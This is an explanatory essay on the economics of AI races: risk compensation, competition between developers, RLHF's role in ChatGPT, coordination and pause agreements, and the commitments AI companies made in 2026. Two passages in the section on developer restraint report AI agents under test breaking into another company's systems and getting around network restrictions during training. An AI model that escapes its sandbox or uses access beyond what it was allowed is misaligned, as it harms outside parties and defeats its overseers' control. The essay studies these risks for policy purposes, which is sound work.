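Developers can use the same chips to make a system more capable or to make it safer. A government that subsidises computing power to encourage safety research may also get more capability work, and the effect on risk depends on the balance between the two. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between these uses.

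Let α measure how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, and let β do the same for performance. A third number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

Suppose a developer has 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, or an 80% chance, and α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, doubling all its computing power raises that chance to 83%. If θ is 1.5, doubling lowers it to 77%, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it.

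A developer could respond by moving more of its computing power to safety, but competition limits how much it will move. For identical competitors, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. They do not estimate θ, which may be low for products such as self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe, and high for systems whose dangers appear only after a developer has won the race. If safety research lowered θ below α/β, cheaper computing power would raise safety instead of lowering it.

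### One more competitor

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about the safety of advanced AI, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic for similar reasons. Both companies became leading competitors. Whether founding them made AI safer depends on how much they sped up other developers, as well as on how careful they were themselves.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

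A toy race shows the effect. Each firm spends a share x of its resources on speed, wins with a probability proportional to x, and avoids disaster with probability 1 − x if it wins. Only a safe victory is worth anything to it. With n identical firms, a small increase in x raises a firm's chance of winning at a proportional rate of (1 − 1/n)/x and lowers its chance of avoiding disaster at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − x). Setting the two equal gives

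x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

Each firm spends 33% on speed when there are two firms, 40% when there are three and 44% when there are five. Adding a third firm therefore does more harm than adding a fourth or fifth.

A careful entrant has a different effect from one that copies the others. If a third firm joins the original two but always spends 10% on speed, the original two raise the share they spend on speed from 33% to 36%. The entrant wins only 12% of the time, but the chance of disaster still falls slightly, from 33.3% to 32.8%. If the entrant spends 20% on speed, the others go up to 38%, and the chance of disaster rises to 34%. In both cases, the benefit of the entrant sometimes winning roughly offsets the harm of hurrying the others. This toy model leaves out anything the entrant teaches its competitors about safety, which could easily matter more.

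According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a cautious public project to make private firms more cautious too. This does not happen in the toy model, where firms regard losing to a careful rival as no better than a catastrophe. Firms that preferred a careful winner to a catastrophe would have less reason to hurry when a careful competitor appeared.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once a market has enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to harm it more than help it. According to Dziuda, this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. In smaller markets, giving every firm more resources brings AGI sooner but can make it safer.

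Subsidising an existing developer that takes safety seriously can also make disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the risk of disaster, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. A very large subsidy to any single developer reduces the risk, because the others can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. However, this requires a government to choose which developer wins.

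### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed 338 people, recruited online, playing a race in pairs. Each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency.

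Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

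Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% resembles a safety improvement that makes the reckless option less dangerous. Risk compensation would have led people to choose that option more often, but they did not, and the rules of the game may explain why. Two players who choose safe development for nine rounds expect 59 units each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against such a rival wins the whole prize and expects about 103 units in the 60% treatment and 99 in the 90% treatment, so the maximum risk had little effect on the expected payoff from the most tempting move. People seem to have been more reckless in a 10% treatment that the researchers added later, but the difference was not statistically significant in their regressions.

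The findings about competition come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest is that players copied their rivals' unsafe choices. When the two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

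The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead was associated with 21 to 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to choose unsafe development.

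Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so it cannot show how much of the recklessness was due to competition. The risk also fell only on the player who had created it, whereas an AI disaster could hit every competitor. A game like this can show whether people respond to a rival's conduct when they know the rules, but not how strongly a company with investors, regulators and a reputation would respond. The kind of player clearly matters, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that AI language models followed more extreme strategies as players than people did.

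### Training from human feedback

The longest-running dispute over whether safety work speeds up AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and a second model learns to predict which output they prefer. Training then pushes the system towards outputs that the second model rates highly.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They wanted to train AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of its behaviour. By 2022, OpenAI was using the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI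 also used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. ChatGPT's success made Google and other companies hurry to compete.

Critics concluded that safety researchers had supplied the step that turned an unreliable text generator into a product. They argued that the resulting revenue and investment had brought dangerous AI closer.

Christiano defended research on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it had added little to AI companies' income so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more valuable over time, but thought this also made it more certain that someone else would have developed it. He argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made progress more abrupt when they found out. He also considered RLHF a necessary first step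 towards more ambitious safety methods, though he did not claim that every improvement to it made AI safer.

Later work gives his point about imitation some support. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a language model on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, without human feedback. In 65% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. But ChatGPT was already out by then, so the researchers knew what a good assistant looked like. OpenAI had also found in its own tests that people preferred models trained with feedback to models trained only on examples. Somebody would probably have built a popular chatbot without Christiano's work, though perhaps some months later.

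How much a few months matter depends on how people use them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies passing through a period of very rapid AI progress. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a hypothetical scenario and does not present them as estimates. Finishing one month sooner leaves less time for safety research and raises the chance to about 77%. As a rough guide, a safety method that saved the companies a month would have to remove about 6% of the remaining hazard to offset that increase. Months saved years earlier, when systems are much weaker, presumably matter less.

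Researchers seem able to separate safety from capability in some kinds of work but not others. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared AI models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities. On many tests, the more capable models also scored as safer, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. On others, such as tests of knowledge that would help someone make weapons, the more capable models did worse. These are correlations across models, so they do not show that safety research makes AI more capable.

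Research into how models work can unexpectedly help engineers design new ones. Safety researchers at Anthropic identified small circuits that let language models continue a pattern they have seen before, and engineers later used tests based on this ability to design new kinds of model. A secure environment that confines an AI agent adds almost nothing to the agent's abilities, but a developer who has one may decide that a more capable agent is safe enough to train.

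### Are developers holding back?

Risk compensation can occur only if developers are showing some restraint that safety work could relax. Developers that already build the most powerful systems they can, like the operator at the ceiling in Trammell's model, cannot respond to better safety methods by building more powerful systems, so those methods lower the risk. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit a "performance boundary". The hostile pair in the earlier example reached it when the powerful system's risk fell to 25%.

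This reply is a strong answer to the claim that safety work is useless in a race. In Gan's scenario, making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the companies keep racing. But the reply also implies that safety research is most valuable to the least careful developers, who benefit only if they adopt it and have little reason to adopt anything that slows them down. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety research may itself make better performance possible, in which case even developers at the boundary would take some extra risk.

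At least one leading developer held back in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, restarting it on 28 August after adding safeguards.

A wider pause came the next month. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got around network restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would pause most other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

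OpenAI was therefore moving more slowly than it could have. Embarrassment and the threat of regulation may have held it back as much as fear of a catastrophe did, but the motive hardly matters for risk compensation. If a training run is on hold for lack of safeguards, adding them lets development continue.

The safeguards may still have lowered the total risk. Suppose a run would have a 4% chance of a serious accident without new safeguards and 1% with them. The safeguards raise the risk from zero to 1% if OpenAI would otherwise have abandoned the run for good, but lower it from 4% to 1% if OpenAI would have restarted anyway. On average, they lower the risk if the chance of a restart without them was above 25%. With several rivals close behind, OpenAI seems unlikely to have stopped permanently, so the safeguards probably did more good than harm.

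The pauses are weaker evidence about OpenAI's competitors. A two-week delay might lead a rival to hurry to catch up, or to relax because the leader has slowed down. The delay is also too short to show up clearly in rivals' release dates, which depend on training runs planned months earlier.

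## Protection and restraint that work only if others join

A developer that pauses alone does nothing about the systems its rivals keep building. The value of many other protective measures also depends on whether others take them. This can leave everyone waiting for someone else to start, though sometimes one participant's move is enough to bring in the rest.

### The lowest stretch of the dike

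On Ihori and McGuire's island, a single government built the dikes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) considered an island without a government, where each owner holds a wedge of land and builds the dike along its coast. The sea comes in where the dike is lowest, so the least careful owner determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule.

Suppose six owners each build a section of a dike. Each extra foot of height costs an owner 10, and raising the whole dike by a foot is worth 15 to each owner, up to a height of 6 feet. If all the others have built to 4 feet, an owner who stops at 3 saves 10 but loses 15, and one who builds to 5 pays 10 and gains nothing. Everyone therefore stays at 4 feet, but by the same reasoning they could stay at any other common height from 0 to 6 feet. At zero, each owner is 30 worse off than at 6 feet, and no owner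 can improve this alone.

Free riding is a different problem, in which contributing is worthwhile for the group but not for the contributor. This would happen if the owners paid into a fund for shared pumps and each 10 paid in gave every owner a benefit of 2.5. Free riding should be worst under what Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule, where only the largest single effort counts. For example, one country's asteroid deflector could protect the whole world, so other countries may leave the job to it.

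Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found, as expected, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their players moved in turn, which makes the weakest-link problem much easier, because someone who has just seen a neighbour build 6 feet of dike has good reason to match it. People do worse when they choose at the same time. In experiments by John Van Huyck and colleagues (1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played a weakest-link game repeatedly, and within ten rounds the lowest choice in every group had fallen to the minimum allowed.

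### Interdependent security

Most protection still does some good when others are unprotected, unlike a dike, which is worthless if it has a gap. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied this kind of protection in *Interdependent Security*, starting with airlines that check bags for bombs. An airline that checks its own passengers' bags can still take on a bomb in a bag from another airline. In 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, and the trial court concluded that the suitcase had started on another airline's flight from Malta.

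Suppose a disaster would cost an airline 1,000. Without checks, the airline has a 20% chance of a disaster from its own passengers' bags. If its neighbour has no checks, it also has a 10% chance of receiving a bomb from the neighbour, which its own checks can't prevent. If the neighbour is protected, checks cut the airline's expected loss from 200 to 0, so they are worth 200. If the neighbour is unprotected, checks cut the chance of disaster from 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) to 10%, so they are worth only 180. They are worth less because a tenth of the time the neighbour's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway.

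If checks cost 190, each airline's expected loss plus the cost of any checks is as follows:

| | Neighbour checks bags | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Airline checks bags | 190 | 290 |
| Airline does not | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable if both check or if neither does, even though each would be 90 better off if both checked. If checking cost less than 180, each airline would check whatever the other did, and if it cost more than 200, neither would.

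Each further unprotected neighbour reduces the value of checks by another tenth, to 162 with two and 146 with three. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that in some situations the incentive to protect oneself approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. It need not fall that far if the other airlines together hand over a fixed number of bags, because dividing those bags among more airlines adds no danger.

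The same arithmetic shows how one airline can lead the others to join. Suppose four airlines have different costs, and the one with the lowest cost decides first.

| Airlines already checking | Value of checks to the next airline | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 140 |
| 1 | 162 | 155 |
| 2 | 180 | 175 |
| 3 | 200 | 195 |

The airline with the lowest checking cost, 140, starts checking even though no other airline does, and each airline that joins makes checking worthwhile for the next. If that cost were 150, no airline would start, and each would face an expected loss of 417. A subsidy of 5 to the airline with the lowest cost would then be enough to protect all four, and it could end once the others had joined.

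Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, worked out when such cascades occur among participants who differ from each other. They also looked for the smallest group whose move is enough to bring in everyone else, and showed that no other group is cheaper to persuade. If all four airlines had a cost of 170, for example, one airline's move would not persuade the others, but moves by two would bring in the remaining two.

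Even when everyone takes some precautions, they usually take too few. *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* (Kunreuther and Muermann, 2007) gives the example of flats in one building, where a fire in one can spread to the next. Suppose two households each have a 20% chance of starting a fire, any fire destroys both flats, and each flat is worth 1,000. If one household reduces its own chance by one percentage point, each household's expected loss falls by 8. Acting alone, a household will pay up to 8 for that reduction, although the two together would pay up to 16.

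Their remedies include making each household liable for fires that spread and requiring a deductible to encourage more care. Lakdawalla and Zanjani reached the opposite conclusion about terrorism, because one owner's guards push attacks towards the neighbours. Subsidising insurance can then discourage excessive protection. A government therefore needs to know whether protection makes the neighbours safer or less safe before deciding whether to encourage it.

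### Stopping a race that could end in disaster

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said he would prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why companies might fail to stop even if they would all like to.

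In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard is the yearly chance of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. It depends only on the more advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. If the firms are level and only one stops, the hazard stays the same, which makes stopping a weakest-link problem.

The first case is a firm whose rival has already stopped. The firm earns 100 a year and discounts the future at 10% a year, so its business is worth 1,000. Another year of progress would raise its profits by 8%, to 108 a year, and its value to 1,080. If the hazard is 10%, the firm has a 90% chance of surviving, so continuing is worth about 972. That is less than the 1,000 it has by stopping, so it stops. At a hazard of 6%, continuing would be worth about 1,015, so it would carry on. In general, the firm stops once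 the proportional gain from progress is below the hazard. It considers only its own profits, so it may accept a danger that the public would not.

Now suppose both firms are still active, and each firm's progress reduces the other's profits by 5% a year. If the hazard stays at 10% and the other numbers are as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
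|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1,000 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after 1 year on average and stops too | 880 |
| Both race until there is a disaster | 588 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after 10 years on average and stops too | 571 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never does | 400 |

Both firms would like to stop together, but neither wants to stop alone. Being able to see at once when the other stops solves this problem, because a firm that stops knows its rival will then want to stop too. Stopping first is therefore worth 1,000, so neither firm has reason to go on.

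Competition can still make the outcome worse. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and doubles every year. A firm with no active rival might gain 4% a year from progress, so it would stop after one year, when the hazard reaches 4%, having faced a 3% chance of disaster. Two equal rivals might each gain 8% a year, because progress also wins customers from the other firm. They could then continue for two years and face an 8% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that with perfect observation the race always ends between the point where a firm with no active rival would stop and the point where two equal rivals would stop.

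Delay weakens the argument because a firm that stops first loses profits and remains in danger until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, both firms can keep racing because each expects the other to, which makes a disaster certain eventually. With the numbers in the table, the average delay would have to be almost nine years for this to happen. Even then, both firms could stop if each expected the other to.

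Shorter delays cause a milder problem. Each firm would prefer to stop second, because it could earn some extra profit before detecting that its rival had stopped. Each may therefore continue for a while after both should have stopped. Neither continues for long when detection is fast, because the extra profit is then small compared with the danger from both continuing.

Distrust does more harm, because each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop racing. If a normal rival would notice within a year on average that the firm had stopped, stopping first is worth 880 against a normal rival and 400 against a fanatic. Racing is worth 588, so stopping first is better only if the firm believes the chance that its rival is normal is above 39%. Below that level, every equilibrium of the model is a race to disaster, even if both firms are in fact normal.

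The firms could instead agree to stop on the same day, but then each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. With the same numbers, if the rival has stopped, keeping the agreement is worth 1,000 and waiting is worth about 982. If the rival is a fanatic, keeping the agreement is worth only 400 and waiting is worth 588. A firm will therefore keep the agreement only if it is at least 91% sure that the other will too. Faster detection strengthens the temptation to wait, because a firm loses less by waiting. It also makes stopping first more attractive, so as detection gets faster, cooperation can become harder before it becomes easier.

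Unlike these firms, actual companies can restart after they stop. This makes stopping first less risky, because a company can resume if its rivals carry on, but it also makes a stop less convincing. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting for later work, along with the problem of sustaining restraint over time.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when one firm stops, the hazard does not fall until the other stops too. Gan instead assumes that each of three AI companies contributes a third of the danger, so one company's restraint helps even if the others carry on. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing through the period of rapid progress takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

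A common rule that was best for all three companies would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. If the rule also made every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, the chance would fall to 4.1%. The rule would nearly halt work on making systems more capable, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

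The gap between the race and the common rule comes from what each company counts when it considers another month of delay. Under a common rule, the companies accept a further month if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by more than 0.25%, which is the cost of getting their profits a month later. A company acting alone counts only its own third of the benefit, so it needs a reduction of 0.75%. It would also lose ground to its rivals in competing for customers, which raises the required reduction to 8.3%, or 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

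If only one company adopts the near-halt, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. The other two companies help a little by cutting the share of their computing power they use for capability from 50% to 35%. If they didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61%. But if the prize for winning were smaller compared with what every surviving company keeps, a little restraint by one company would make its rivals speed up.

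Gan's formulas imply that the restrained company's chance of winning the commercial contest falls from a third to about 1%. Even after counting its better chance of survival, it is about a fifth worse off than in the race, while each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles. This is the main reason to expect little voluntary restraint from a company that considers only its own profits, even when restraint would do the public a lot of good.

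The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so there is much less to gain.

The result also depends on safety research continuing during the delay. In the scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, so the companies wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it.

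### How much warning an agreement needs

A shared rule for companies in one country does not cover foreign developers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause. One is six months ahead, and the other might continue in secret. If it does, it catches up in 12 months rather than six, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

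The leader has to discover the breach and restart within those 12 months. Gan assumes that each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement without an answer gets 3.2, and the country left waiting gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the breach in time, it restarts and both get 1.0. With a chance q of discovery, cheating is therefore worth

3.2 − 2.2q

This is less than 2.5 if q is above 32%. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but if q were 32%, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time.

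A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32%. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because that is what it gains from a pause compared with a race. At Gan's assumed prices, the cost reaches this limit when the warning time falls to 6.9 months.

The warning time shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply and the gap between them stays the same. Computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's example, so the later a follower starts to cheat, the faster it can catch up.

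| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement lasts 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so there could be no agreement at the original cost.

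These dates matter for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035. An agreement can last longer if both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause, because the research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement to 25.5 months. Limiting the growth of computing power would address the cause more directly, because the follower's catch-up time shrinks only as its computing power grows.

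The results are sensitive to the national payoffs, which Gan assumes. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, even though the leader in the example would restart on schedule and still reach the final stage first. If only the final stage mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to keep. In the main example, the leader responds to a breach by racing because it would rather race than be left behind. But if Gan uses the scenario's own estimate that a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after a breach, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

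### Whether self-interest could produce a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that states could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically important kind of work. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025.

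In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W measures the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both states lose C. C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race.

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so its payoff is 0.5. In one of the paper's main cases, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, and its payoff is

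0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is below 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so each state then prefers to pause as long as the other does. If the other state is racing, the same method gives a higher threshold, and pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9. Between these two values, there are two stable outcomes, one where both states race and one where both pause, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9, both states pause whatever each expects the other to do. If one state is well ahead, there are also values of C at which the leader pauses and the other races.

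The 15% is an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave the same speed advantage, the two thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6.8 and 32. A government that thought the risk was modest would therefore have to consider catastrophe much worse before it agreed to pause.

A more serious problem is that a state that "pauses" in the model can still win the race, and it wins safely. Two states that pause are therefore both still developing superintelligence, but with great care, whereas under an actual moratorium neither would develop it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state and a state racing alone is certain to win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so a moratorium can hold only if C is above about 5.7.

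In that version, a state whose rival is racing never gains by pausing, however terrible a catastrophe would be. The rival will develop the technology either way, with the same 15% chance of disaster, so pausing only gives up the chance to win. Pausing could still make sense if a race between two states were more dangerous than development by one state alone. Self-interest can sustain a moratorium once both states trust each other to observe it, but cannot start one. This result is much closer to the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin* than to the range in which each state pauses whatever the other does.

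Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite polls, open letters, Britain's 2023 safety summit and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI from the same year. These are signs of concern, but they do not show that any government considers a catastrophe several times worse than losing the race. The trend has also not been all in one direction, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

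### What companies have promised

By late 2026, AI companies had made several promises about safety and speed, but no court could enforce any of them. Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

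The change fits the models fairly well. A company with a large lead can pause without losing the race, while one in a close race would lose a lot by pausing alone. But restraint is most needed in a close race, which is when the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise. If several companies adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause. A promise to pause if the main rivals also paused would still apply in a close race.

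Amodei came nearer to that in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything by saying so. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay.

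Evaluators inside a company do not slow it down, but they could help its rivals learn sooner that it has stopped, though only if companies let them report what they see to people outside the company. An evaluator who can speak only to the company's own managers may improve its safety but gives its competitors no reason to stop.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed with President Trump to introduce internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. According to its text, the steps might later become law, but that would make the audits compulsory without limiting the speed of development.

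| Commitment | Does it depend on others? | Can anyone enforce it? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pause pledge | No | No | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Yes, on the size of its lead | No | Only if it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's promise to do the same | It answers Anthropic's | No | No |
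| Amodei's call for a coordinated pace | Yes | No | Only if others agree |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed together | No | No |

In Gan's scenario, the accord does not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from being early. Audits could still lower the risk by leading companies to do more safety work. If every company spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, as mentioned earlier, even though the companies would also shift computing power from serving customers to improving capability. But that is a fivefold increase in safety spending, and the accord does not require any particular amount.

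### The case for moving first

The commitment to admit evaluators is a small example of one company's move leading another to join. Matching that promise required little of OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that the company would also match a promise to stop training. Still, someone had to go first, and the natural candidate is a participant that gives up unusually little by doing so or has unusually strong concerns. In the airline example, a single airline with slightly lower costs than the others was enough to protect all four.

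Moving first can be sensible even when others will probably not follow, if the move is visible and reversible. Suppose one of the two racing firms from the earlier table stops for three months. If its rival carries on, the firm loses about 2% of its later profits, which reduces the value of racing from 588 to about 576. If its rival also stops, and both then stop for good, the firm's value rises to about 960. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of this is above roughly 3%. That figure is optimistic, because a rival that knows the stop will last only three months may wait for it to end. A company could reduce this problem by promising to extend its pause for as long as its rivals also pause.

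People outside the companies have more reason than the companies do to want one of them to restrain itself first. In Gan's scenario of three companies, one company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. The company loses by it, but a government or charity that cared about the catastrophe could compensate the company with much less money than the public's gain is worth. The objection is that the most careful company would then have less influence over the technology, its regulation and competitors' habits. Gan's model leaves out this loss of influence, which could outweigh the benefit if the careful company's methods would otherwise have spread.

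A leader with a head start has the strongest case for pausing alone. Gan estimates that if both countries in the example paused for a year and continued safety research, the global chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 27%, or to 29% if only the leader paused. An agreement would therefore add very little until the leader was about to be overtaken, which would happen if it paused for much longer than a year, because the follower would be catching up. The estimate assumes that the first country to finish makes everyone safe, including from the other country's unfinished systems. If the follower's programme remained dangerous after the leader had finished, the leader's pause would do much less good, and the follower would have to show restraint too.

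## How much to spend when the risk responds

Published estimates of what societies should pay to avoid catastrophe rarely account for how people react to the spending. They compare the value of lowering the risk with the price, and assume that spending lowers it directly.

### Estimates with a fixed effect

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.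 They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A cut of that size would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes easily.

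Now add a response factor. Without reactions, the package leaves a risk of 1.75%, which the factor multiplies.

| Response factor | Risk this decade | Value of the change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.715% | $872 billion |
| 1 | 1.75% | $646 billion |
| 1.02 | 1.785% | $420 billion |
| 1.04 | 1.82% | $194 billion |
| 1.1 | 1.925% | −$485 billion |

The package is worth $400 billion only up to a factor of just over 1.02, because it leaves about 95% of the risk in place. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk, which would make the package worth its cost up to a factor of about 1.32.

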